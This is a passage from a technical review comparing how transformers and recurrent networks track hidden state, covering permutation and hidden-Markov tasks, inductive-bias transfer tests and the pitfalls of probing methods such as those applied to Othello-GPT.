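| Overwrite | x = 2 | Fail on longer sequences | Works at all lengths | Works at all lengths |
| Change the old value | x = x + 5 | Fail on longer sequences | Works at all lengths | Works at all lengths |
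| Swap | (x, y) = (y, x) | Do not fully learn the training lengths | Fails just beyond the training lengths | Works to about 10 times the training length |

The transformers with rotary position encodings reached about 10 times the training length before getting worse, while those without position encodings got worse immediately.

The recurrent models did better on every kind of update, but the theory explains only part of the pattern. Even a fixed-precision transformer can in principle track variables that are set once, so the failures in the first row must come from training. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2 can in principle handle swaps at any length, but the trained models stopped working at about 10 times the training length. With β up to 1, the network did better on the third kind of update than an earlier theorem suggested. That theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and the researchers prove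 that rounding lets such a network track some repeating patterns.

The advantage largely disappeared after training on ordinary text. Two language models with 7 billion parameters, a transformer and a hybrid that includes Gated DeltaNet with β up to 2, performed at chance on swaps at every length. A network may be able to make the right kind of update without learning to use it. Commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol handled the first two kinds well, but on the other two they fell to chance on long inputs, between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

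Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) provide a closer comparison in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, because their recurrent network learns from a transformer's activations. They train a small network alongside the transformer to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current vector and the next symbol. The prediction error also trains the transformer. The small network can then run by itself as a recurrent network, using each prediction as its next state.

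One experiment on A5 used a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 12 symbols and a smaller recurrent network that took its first state from the transformer, then continued alone. The recurrent network was still more than 95% accurate at 36 symbols, while the transformers failed beyond 12. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained directly on 36 symbols also failed. The recurrent network had 2.62 million parameters and the transformer 6.43 million, so size does not explain the difference.

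This is good evidence that reusing one update rule helps a network generalize to longer sequences. But two layers is very shallow for this task, since combining the symbols in pairs would need six layers for 36 symbols. The experiment does not show that a deeper transformer would fail, and 36 symbols is still a short sequence.

The extra prediction task also made the transformer's own representation more compact. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on random routes through Manhattan and measured how many dimensions the final-layer activations effectively used. Adding the task reduced the number from 160 to 53 and raised the share of valid routes under forced random detours from 85% to 95%. Training a transformer to predict several future symbols at once gave 58 dimensions and the same 95%, so most of this improvement does not depend on a recurrent update. It may come from training the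 network to represent more of the future.

### Learning a hidden Markov model

Unlike permutation tasks, which have an exact state, hidden Markov models usually leave some uncertainty about the state. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compared transformers and recurrent networks on six processes, mostly hidden Markov models, with sequences of 120 symbols. The recurrent network had one layer of width 64 and used the ReLU function instead of gates. The transformers had one to seven layers of width 512. In most tasks, the training data included the correct belief or state at every step.

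The recurrent network learned every task at the full length. The transformers' performance depended on how quickly the influence of past symbols fades in a process. In a process with random transition probabilities, only the last few symbols matter much, and a shallow transformer was enough. After training, a two-layer transformer and the recurrent network had almost the same loss, 1.4011 and 1.4014.

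Processes in which every past symbol keeps affecting the current state were much harder for the transformers. In one of them, each symbol has its own circular ordering of five states and moves the hidden state one place along it. The permutations from almost any choice of different orderings generate A5, so this is again the hard case of permutation tracking. The transformers' final training loss was about 0.67 with five layers and 0.68 with six, but 0.003 with seven. Combining symbols in pairs covers 64 symbols with six layers and 128 with seven, so the improvement came where the depth argument predicts. The recurrent network's loss was below 0.000001.

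The hardest task used the same process but hid the state almost all the time. The network had to predict the next symbol, and most symbols were random. At each step, a marker had a 1 in 120 chance of appearing, and the symbol after it revealed the state. The recurrent network learned this task too, but none of the transformers did, even on short stretches. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference on S5. When they removed most of the state labels from the training data, the LSTM still learned the task, but the transformers often failed.

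On the tasks with belief labels, Hu and colleagues partly remedied the problem by feeding the transformer's output back in as input every eight symbols, which gave it something like a recurrent state. Transformers with three and four layers could then handle 60 symbols, which they could not before, but one pass through the training data took a three-layer transformer about 610 seconds instead of 94.

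### Reconciling the results on hidden Markov models

These results seem to contradict the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, in which a transformer tracked hidden Markov models far better than an LSTM did. But the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Hu and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The same throughout training | New in every sequence, with its probabilities in a header |
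| Symbols to follow | 120 | 20 |
| Recurrent network | One simple layer, width 64 | Nine LSTM layers, width 256 |
| Its training | Up to 2 million steps of 256 sequences | 100,000 steps of 64 sequences |
| Its starting learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

The two papers' findings on transformers don't really conflict. Agarwal and colleagues drew their transition probabilities at random, so the influence of the past probably fades quickly in most of their processes. Their sequences were also short enough for five layers of pairing to cover. Hu and colleagues found that transformers do well under these conditions.

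Agarwal and colleagues tested their best transformer on longer sequences, and its error rose from 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols to 0.012 at 30 and 0.029 at 50. They take the smooth rise as strong evidence that the transformer had learned a recursive method that works at any position. But if old symbols hardly matter, a network that combines only the recent ones would also get worse gradually. Testing the transformer on a process in which the influence of old symbols never fades would distinguish the two explanations.

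The conflict over recurrent networks is harder to resolve. The most likely cause is that Hu and colleagues used a fixed process, which is easier to learn than applying new rules from a header. Their recurrent network also had its clearest lead on tasks that involve moving between definite states, which is simpler than multiplying probabilities.

The belief labels are a less likely explanation. The recurrent network learned the task with rare markers without using such labels, and the four-layer LSTMs that Riechers and colleagues trained on fixed processes learned the beliefs from next-symbol prediction alone. It is also unclear whether the two studies used different training targets, because Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the next symbol in one place and the hidden state in another.

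The LSTM's depth and training could still explain much of its failure, especially since it was trained on far fewer sequences than Hu and colleagues' network. Training the nine-layer LSTM on a fixed process and a one-layer recurrent network on new ones could separate these causes, but neither study did this.

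## Whether learned state carries over to new tasks

The permutation and hidden Markov tasks test whether a network can track a changing state when training rewards it for doing so. Transfer tests check whether a network that learned the state by predicting symbols will use it to learn a new task. This is a stricter test than decoding the state with a probe. The researcher trains the probe to find the state, so it succeeds if the state is anywhere in the activations in a readable form. When a network learns a new task from a few examples, nothing directs it to the state, and it may fit the examples using an easier feature, such as the last symbol.

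*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* describes this problem in language models, where fine-tuning may not bring out a decodable feature if an easier one hides it. Decoding can miss other failures. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) controlled a simulated pole on a cart by planning ahead with a copy of the simulator. When they added noise to the copy's predicted transitions, a probe could still read the state perfectly, but the controller earned less and less reward.

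One can also test whether a network has learned the state by using only its predictions. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until the board is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations (compression), and two that lead to different states should not (distinction). They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, and nearly all the predicted turns were legal. The best transformer scored 0.99 or more for distinction but only 0.50 for compression, so it often treated two routes to the same place differently.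 Teoh and colleagues trained on the same routes for six epochs instead of one and got 0.65 for compression. Their extra task of predicting the next internal vector raised this to 0.71, while predicting several future symbols did not help. None of these experiments included a recurrent network.

### How the inductive bias probe works

The inductive bias probe, which Vafa and colleagues introduced in 2025, directly tests whether a network reuses learned state by fine-tuning the network on small tasks that assign random labels to world states. Each of the 100 tasks has 100 labelled sequences and starts from a fresh copy of the same pretrained network.

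Two scores summarise the copies' predictions on other sequences. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, measures how often two sequences with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, measures how often two sequences with different states get different predictions. Accuracy would be less informative because the examples don't determine the label of a state they leave out, though a network that uses the state should still label it consistently.

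Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line of three positions, and the symbols are L, R and S (stay). The positions have random labels y₁, y₂ and y₃. The only labelled walks are S, which ends at 1; R R L, which ends at 2; and R R, which ends at 3. One network learns a label for each position, and another learns a label for each last symbol. Both fit the three examples equally well, but their predictions differ on new walks.

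| New walk | Final position | Prediction from position | Prediction from last symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| S S | 1 | y₁ | y₁ |
| R L | 1 | y₁ | y₂ |
| R | 2 | y₂ | y₃ |
| R R S L | 2 | y₂ | y₂ |
| R S R | 3 | y₃ | y₃ |
| R R S | 3 | y₃ | y₁ |

Two different labels, such as y₁ and y₂, are equal in half of all random labellings. The network that uses position therefore gives the same prediction for both members of every same-state pair and different predictions for half of the different-state pairs, which is the best one can expect. The network that uses the last symbol gives matching predictions for only half of the same-state pairs. Of the 12 different-state pairs, three always get matching predictions and the other nine get different predictions half the time, so predictions differ for 4.5/12, or 0.375, of these pairs.

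Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The formulas 2 × agreement − 1 for R-IB and 2 × disagreement for D-IB would do this. With these formulas, the first network scores 1 on both, and the second scores 0 on R-IB and 0.75 on D-IB. A network that always predicts the same label scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, which is why the test needs both scores.

### Five architectures on a line and on a board

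Vafa and colleagues applied the test to the line of five positions and to Othello. Each pair in the table lists R-IB, then D-IB. The networks without pretraining learned the same small tasks from random initial weights.

| Network | Line: no pretraining | Line: pretrained | Othello: no pretraining | Othello: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.346, 0.749 | 0.574, 0.803 | 0.228, 0.990 | 0.632, 0.797 |
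| LSTM | 0.456, 0.718 | 0.782, 0.921 | 0.438, 0.681 | 0.563, 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.742 | 0.483, 0.677 | 0.708, 0.843 | 0.703, 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.771 | 0.571, 0.866 | 0.303, 0.929 | 0.682, 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.785 | 0.617, 0.864 | 0.468, 0.896 | 0.653, 0.694 |

On the line task, the pretrained LSTM scored highest and the transformer lowest. The transformer also did consistently worse than the other models on shorter lines. On Othello, the transformer had the highest R-IB and the LSTM the lowest, but their D-IB scores differed by less than the standard error of about 0.03.

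On the line, the LSTM's R-IB is 0.19 higher than the transformer's without pretraining and 0.30 higher with it, so pretraining explains only part of the LSTM's lead. D-IB gives better evidence that the LSTM learned something reusable, because pretraining raised the LSTM's score from 0.718 to 0.921 and slightly lowered the transformer's.

One possible explanation is that the LSTM keeps a running position while the transformer keeps an average of the moves, which also depends on the length of the walk. The test walks have every length from 1 to 100, so two walks that end at the same position usually have different lengths. If attention averages the moves, as it does on the grid, a walker three steps to the right has an average of 0.3 after 10 moves and 0.03 after 90. A network that learns labels for these averages from a few examples will often label the same position inconsistently.

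If this is right, the transformer's high encoding fit on the grid and its low R-IB on the line could have the same cause. The fit on the grid uses average displacement and time as separate coordinates, so it can be high even if the transformer represents the same position differently at different times. But Vafa and colleagues did not check whether their transformer stores an average.

The transformer may also never have learned the line as well as the LSTM did. Every network's top predictions were always legal, which is the evidence that they all learned it. But a network that always predicted "stay" would also pass this test, because staying in place is legal everywhere on the line. Prediction losses would show whether the networks learned the line equally well, but the appendix doesn't give them for this task.

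The networks also differed in size. All had a width of 768, but the transformer had 12 layers, while the LSTM had two on the line task and six on Othello. Excluding embeddings, the transformer had about 85 million parameters by the standard formulas, and the LSTM had about 9 million on the line task and 28 million on Othello. Vafa and colleagues chose two layers for the recurrent networks on the line task because that gave a lower loss, and they do not mention choosing the transformer's number of layers this way.

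The Othello scores are harder to interpret. Pretraining barely changed the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB from 0.843 to 0.624, so by this measure the transformer became no better at using the board and possibly worse. Even without pretraining, a transformer may score well because it is not very sensitive to move order. Two openings that reach the same board fill the same squares, so they contain the same moves in a different order, and averaging the moves makes them look alike.

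Vafa and colleagues anticipated this problem. They used only the 210 ten-move openings that lead to one chosen board, so the complete openings all contain the same moves in different orders. But the test also uses partial openings, which often contain different moves, so a network could still distinguish many boards by their set of moves alone. The Othello scores also come entirely from positions leading to a single early board.

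### Whether fine-tuning speed explains the ranking

A network might score badly only because it needs more than 100 examples or more than 100 fine-tuning steps. Vafa and colleagues varied both numbers on Othello. The table shows how the number of steps affects the results, again with R-IB first.

| Fine-tuning steps | LSTM | Transformer | Plain recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.805, 0.510 | 0.775, 0.585 | 0.759, 0.631 |
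| 50 | 0.576, 0.605 | 0.712, 0.619 | 0.670, 0.756 |
| 100 | 0.563, 0.610 | 0.703, 0.624 | 0.632, 0.797 |
| 500 | 0.553, 0.615 | 0.714, 0.629 | 0.550, 0.868 |

After 10 steps, the LSTM has a higher R-IB than the transformer, but only because it still gives many sequences the same label. From 50 steps on, both scores hardly change, so a difference in how fast the two models learn cannot explain why the transformer does better. The plain recurrent network's score is still changing at 500 steps, and its rank depends on when training stops.

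The number of examples matters more. When it rises from 100 to 500, the transformer becomes less consistent about the same board (its score falls from 0.703 to 0.578) but better at separating different boards (0.624 to 0.853). The LSTM changes in the same way, from 0.563 to 0.483 on consistency and from 0.610 to 0.832 on separation. The transformer has the higher R-IB at every number of examples tested.

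There is no such check for the line, where the LSTM leads. Slow learning should produce a high R-IB and a low D-IB, as in the first row of the table. On the line, the transformer scores below the LSTM on both, so slow learning alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the appendix lists the same learning rate for every architecture, and a rate that suits a two-layer LSTM may not suit a 12-layer transformer.

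### Transfer to questions about the board

Predicting random labels is an artificial task, so Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to answer three questions about the board after each move. The table gives their accuracy with and without pretraining.

| Question | Transformer: without, with | LSTM: without, with | Mamba-2: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more black or white discs? | 0.754, 0.956 | 0.786, 0.901 | 0.821, 0.970 |
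| Does black have more discs in the top or bottom half? | 0.855, 0.965 | 0.864, 0.927 | 0.891, 0.976 |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 0.967, 0.996 | 0.953, 0.982 | 0.969, 0.995 |

Pretraining helped here. On the first question, it cut the transformer's error rate from about 25% to 4%, and the LSTM's from 21% to 10%. The transformer gained more, even though pretraining had not improved its scores on the inductive bias probe. Mamba-2, a recurrent model, did about as well as the transformer or slightly better, so good transfer on Othello does not require attention.

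Across all ten networks in Vafa and colleagues' published scores, those with a higher ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which combines the two probe scores, were less accurate on the three questions. Vafa and colleagues conclude instead that networks with better probe scores transfer better, and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 between this ratio and performance. They give these correlations without signs, and recalculating them for accuracy from the published scores gives the same sizes with a negative sign.

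The largest correlations are mostly due to the plain recurrent network without pretraining. Its D-IB is almost 1, so its ratio is about 23, while every other ratio is below 5. It also did by far the worst on the edge question. Without this network, the correlations with accuracy are between −0.43 and −0.55. The published scores therefore do not support the claim that a better probe score predicts better transfer.

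The two tests may disagree because they suit different kinds of representation. Two boards one move apart share most of their discs. A network that stores the board square by square can easily learn to count discs, but it will tend to give similar boards the same label. This tendency helps with counting questions but lowers D-IB when the labels are random. A low D-IB on Othello therefore does not show that the network fails to represent the board. The tendency does not explain a low R-IB, though, because two openings that reach the same board should get the same label however the network stores it.

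### Boards with the same legal moves

Researchers can decode the board from Othello-GPT, yet networks trained on Othello do not fully rely on it in new tasks. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks rely partly on the set of legal next moves, which is coarser than the board itself. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and telling them apart then does little to help a network predict the next move.

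To test this, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The Mamba models often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true boards. The researchers also calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. On the line, for example, every move is legal at positions 2, 3 and 4, while one move is illegal at each end.

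| Network | Line: same moves | Line: different moves | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separates states better when their legal moves differ. This fits the suggestion, but boards with different legal moves may differ in more squares, which would also make them easier to separate.

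The table does not show that transformers group states by legal moves more than recurrent networks do. On Othello, the gap between the two kinds of pair is 0.17 for the transformer, 0.28 for the plain recurrent network and 0.24 for Mamba. One might expect the transformer to have the largest gap, because it can look up earlier moves instead of carrying the whole board forward.

Grouping by legal moves also explains little of the transformer's weakness on the line, because the gap is about 0.08 for both the transformer and the LSTM, and the transformer is well behind even on positions with different legal moves.

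### Planetary orbits and the effect of fine-tuning

The best-known experiment by Vafa and colleagues tested only a transformer. They trained it on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its predictions fitted a different, nonsensical law in each sample of solar systems.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that a transformer can learn the force if its design favours the right solution. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random code at the start, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these codes with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates. They also added noise to the inputs during training, so the model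 learned to correct small errors.

They then varied how many past positions the transformer could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two positions, the force reached 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Physics suggests why. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

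and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the force, whereas one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can continue the ellipse. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions.

Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that several world models can fit equally well when the training data contain only one kind of task. A recurrent network might not learn the gravitational force either, because its hidden state could store the shape of the elliptical orbit instead. Liu and colleagues used ordinary probes rather than fine-tuning on new tasks, so their result shows that the force is easy to decode but not whether the transformer would reuse it.

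Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and fitted a linear probe to the frozen transformer. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.05 when they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, and 0.65 when they fine-tuned only the last layer. In the deeper layers, the similarity between activations before and after full fine-tuning, measured by CKA, fell below 0.2, and information about speed and distance became weaker.

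The choice of fine-tuning data may have caused some of this damage. Every star in that data had the same mass, while the masses in pretraining varied widely, so the network could ignore mass without making more errors. But this cannot explain all of the original result, because Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned on 9,000 systems with varied masses and still did not recover Newton's law.

The finding by Internò and colleagues is compatible with the original one, because the transformer held usable information about the force but ordinary fine-tuning did not use it well. However, it changes what a low score on the inductive bias probe means, since the score depends on both what a network learned before fine-tuning and how fine-tuning alters it. If fine-tuning disrupts a 12-layer transformer more than a two-layer LSTM, that could explain some of the LSTM's lead on the line. Internò and colleagues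 did not repeat the tests on the line or on Othello. Freezing the networks in those tests and training only a new output layer would help separate the two effects.

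## What probes and similarity scores can show

An ordinary probe avoids the damage that fine-tuning can do, but its score depends on the researcher's choices, including the labels. The board representation in the same Othello-GPT network looked nonlinear in 2022 but linear in 2023, when it was probed with different labels.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the squares played. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. They then fitted probes that classified each square as black, white or empty.

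The linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% or so they got wrong on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 25% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) reached a different conclusion by relabelling each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

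| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let s be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. A disc is black exactly when m × s = 1. A linear probe computes w₁m + w₂s + b, which would have to be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). But the two values in each pair add up to 2b, so b would have to be both positive and negative. A hidden layer can compute the product, so the nonlinear probe of 2022 was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colours.

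The same problem could create a false difference between architectures. If a transformer stored discs as "mine" and "yours" while an LSTM stored them as black and white, a linear probe would score higher on whichever network matched the researcher's labels. In this case, fitting separate probes for black's turns and white's turns would remove the false difference, because "mine" always means the same colour within one player's turns.

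Both teams also changed the network's internal representation of the board to see whether its predicted moves changed to match. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed one disc flipped. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the network's top-ranked moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations unchanged. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues simply added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the residual stream, and got an average of 0.10 errors.

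The network therefore uses the board, but perhaps not for every prediction. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, changing the board still changed the predictions, so the network may have more than one way to find legal moves.

The computation that produces the board representation may also be less orderly than the representation itself. Researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 argued that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules that each cover a few squares. Under one rule, a move at A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied makes the network more likely to represent the discs on B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

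A transformer has to carry out many checks in parallel, so even a systematic method might look like a collection of separate checks. A recurrent network could instead store the Othello board and apply one flipping rule to it after every move. A probe for the board cannot show whether a trained network does this, because a correct board gets the same score however the network computed it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also succeeds on a one-layer Othello-GPT, so a good score does not require depth.

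Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, compared models with each other instead of using probes, because they were concerned that a probe may pick up accidental correlations and does not show how a network arranges the squares relative to one another. They trained seven language models on Othello and learned a linear map from one model's final activations to another's. The models' activations matched closely, and in some cases the method reached 99% accuracy without training on paired examples.

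The study shows that the seven models share some structure, but part of that structure could be information that every model receives directly, such as the latest move. All seven, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, are transformers, so the study does not show whether a recurrent network would match them.

### How much of the activity the state takes up

A probe can also give two networks the same score when the state accounts for very different shares of the variance in their activations. Suppose networks A and B both have 128-dimensional activations and encode a two-dimensional state perfectly, along two directions with a variance of 1 each. The other 126 directions add a total variance of 0.105 in network A, so the state makes up 95% of the variance. In network B they add 2, so the state makes up 50%.

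The decoding fit is 1 for both networks, while the encoding fit is 0.95 for A and 0.50 for B. Each network's output layer can read the state as the probe does, giving the other 126 directions a weight of zero. Both networks can then make the same predictions, and neither has an advantage in using the state.

Two networks with the same pair of encoding fits can also look either almost identical or quite different by CKA. Suppose A's extra activity spreads evenly over its 126 directions and is unrelated to B's. The CKA is then 0.99 if B's extra variance also spreads evenly, but 0.58 if it all lies along one direction.

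Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found this kind of imbalance in trained networks. In one experiment, a small feed-forward network received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one input and whether the sum of four others was odd. It learned both perfectly, but the first, easier feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on the harder feature first closed only part of the gap.

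The network still used the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about either feature, without changing its answer about the other, by pushing the activations along that feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push because it accounted for less of the variance in the activations.

Architecture also affected the imbalance. In image networks trained to name the colour, texture and shape of objects, colour accounted for the most variance in networks without residual connections, and shape in those with them. Lampinen and colleagues did not train recurrent networks. But if residual connections can change which feature accounts for the most variance, transformers' higher encoding fits on the grid walks may not mean that they use the walker's position more than recurrent networks do.

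Variance in a network's activations could still matter when the network learns a new task. A new output layer that starts near zero learns fastest along the directions with the most variance, so a state that accounts for much of the variance may be easier to reuse. Testing this requires training the network on a new task, as in the inductive bias probe of Vafa and colleagues.

### Controls for a probe

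The most common control is a network with random weights. Even random weights pass on some information about the input, so this control shows how much of the probe's score comes from training. A fair comparison measures how much training improves each architecture's score over its own random baseline, because these baselines can differ. In a transformer with small random weights, attention is nearly uniform and averages the symbols, which on the grid already gives the walker's average displacement. In an LSTM whose forget gates start near 0.5, a symbol's contribution to the cell shrinks to about 1/256 after eight steps.

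A random network does not show how much the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed this with a second task that has random labels. They fitted probes to ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary has a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe has to memorise it. They defined

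selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | First | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | First | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The three probes on the first layer are equally accurate, but the largest can memorise almost any set of labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still recommends this formula, explaining that when selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe relied on irrelevant features.

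The linear probes are also more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second, possibly because the word is easier to identify from the first. A similar effect could distort a comparison between architectures. A transformer's residual stream starts as an encoding of the current symbol, so the symbol may be easier to identify there than in an LSTM's hidden state. That would make probes on the transformer less selective even if both networks encoded the world state equally well.

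*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection to control tasks, which assume that a representation contains nothing about random labels. If the labels depend on the word and the representation identifies the word, the probe can use that information to predict them. The paper's method scored 74% on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 20 points less than on the real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that the method added little knowledge of its own.

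The probe's size relative to the data also matters, and even a linear probe has many parameters when the network is wide. Even if the d activations are unrelated to the state, least squares will reach an average R² of d/(n − 1) on the n examples used for the fit. With 257 examples, this is 0.25 for a network width of 64 and 0.75 for a width of 192. Probe scores from networks of different widths are therefore comparable only on examples that weren't used for the fit.

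Studies differ in the data they hold out to test their probes. Li and colleagues split their Othello data at random, so positions from one game could be in both the training and test sets, whereas Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* holds out whole combinations of position and time for its encoding fits. For the recurrent networks' decoding fits, it holds out individual data points, so the probe's training data usually includes other walks to the same place. Holding out whole states is a stricter test, because the probe's coordinates have to extend to places that weren't in its training data.

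Another control is to shuffle the training data. In a small study posted on an online forum in 2026, one researcher trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters in seven domains, including Othello, Bach's music and aircraft tracks. Some models trained on real sequences, some on sequences with the symbols shuffled within each one, and some on data with the symbols shuffled across all sequences.

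The aircraft test copied activations from one flight into another and measured whether the predictions changed to suit the phase of the flight they came from, such as climbing or cruising. The effect was 0.47 when the network was trained on real data, 0.31 when the readings were shuffled within each flight, and zero when they were shuffled across all flights. About two-thirds of the effect remained after shuffling within flights, even though the network had never seen the readings in order. A probe or intervention that works equally well after such shuffling detects which symbols tend to occur together, rather than how the world changes.

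A probe can also succeed by reading the position in the sequence. In Othello, for example, the number of discs on the board nearly equals the number of moves. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models that reason in steps, uses two controls for this. One gives all activations from the same step a single random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying the step. The other shuffles the real labels among activations from the same step.

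All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes therefore detected more than the step number. This control is especially useful for comparing architectures because a GPT-2-style transformer receives position codes as input, while a recurrent network has to count the steps.

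Even a probe that passes all these tests can find something the network hardly uses. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this in 16 language models. They trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers were correct, then applied it to another model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, depending on the method.

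### Matching sites and layers

Comparing an LSTM with a transformer requires choosing which activations to use from each. The two networks have parts with similar roles, but none correspond exactly.

| Role | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Carries information to later steps | Hidden states and cells of all layers | Keys and values at all positions so far |
| Feeds the output layer | Top hidden state | Final residual stream at the latest position |
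| Holds intermediate results within a step | Hidden states of lower layers | Residual stream between blocks |

The LSTM's top hidden state has two of these roles, which matters in the grid walks. On walks that return to the origin, the two numbers that determine the odds of the next move account for about 0.91 of the variance in the recurrent networks' top layer, so in this respect the layer looks more like the end of a transformer than the stage just after attention. On the other two kinds of walk, the quantities that determine the next move account for only 0.43 and 0.13 of the variance, so the resemblance does not always hold.

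The choice of stage can also change the conclusion about transformers themselves, because their representations can look almost universal at one stage and specific to the task at the next. When Brenner and colleagues compared transformers trained on different kinds of walk, CKA just after attention was as high as 0.97. For one pair of walks, CKA fell from 0.82 before the MLP to 0.43 after it. The study's comparison with recurrent networks leaves out the transformer's normalisation layers, because recurrent networks have no equivalent.

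Interventions also work differently in the two families. Changing a recurrent network's full state at one step affects everything the network carries forward. In Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues had to repeat the change at several layers, because the next layer otherwise tended to restore the original disc. Changing the vector at the latest position also leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged, so the model can recompute the original board from them at the next position. If a single edit has less effect on a transformer than on an LSTM, that may only be because the transformer has more copies of the information.

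Many researchers try several layers and report the best one, which favours the network with more layers. Suppose every layer has the same true score and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of 24 measurements from a 12-layer transformer, two per layer, will be about 0.06 too high on average, while the higher of two LSTM measurements will be only about 0.02 too high. The transformer then appears to lead by about 0.04 when there is no difference. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which makes the real bias smaller.

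*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same problem for similarity scores, where researchers can search over every pair of layers. It notes that statistical corrections exist but studies of representational similarity had not yet used them. A simple alternative is to choose the layer using one part of the data and report its score on another.

### Inputs that attention copies forward

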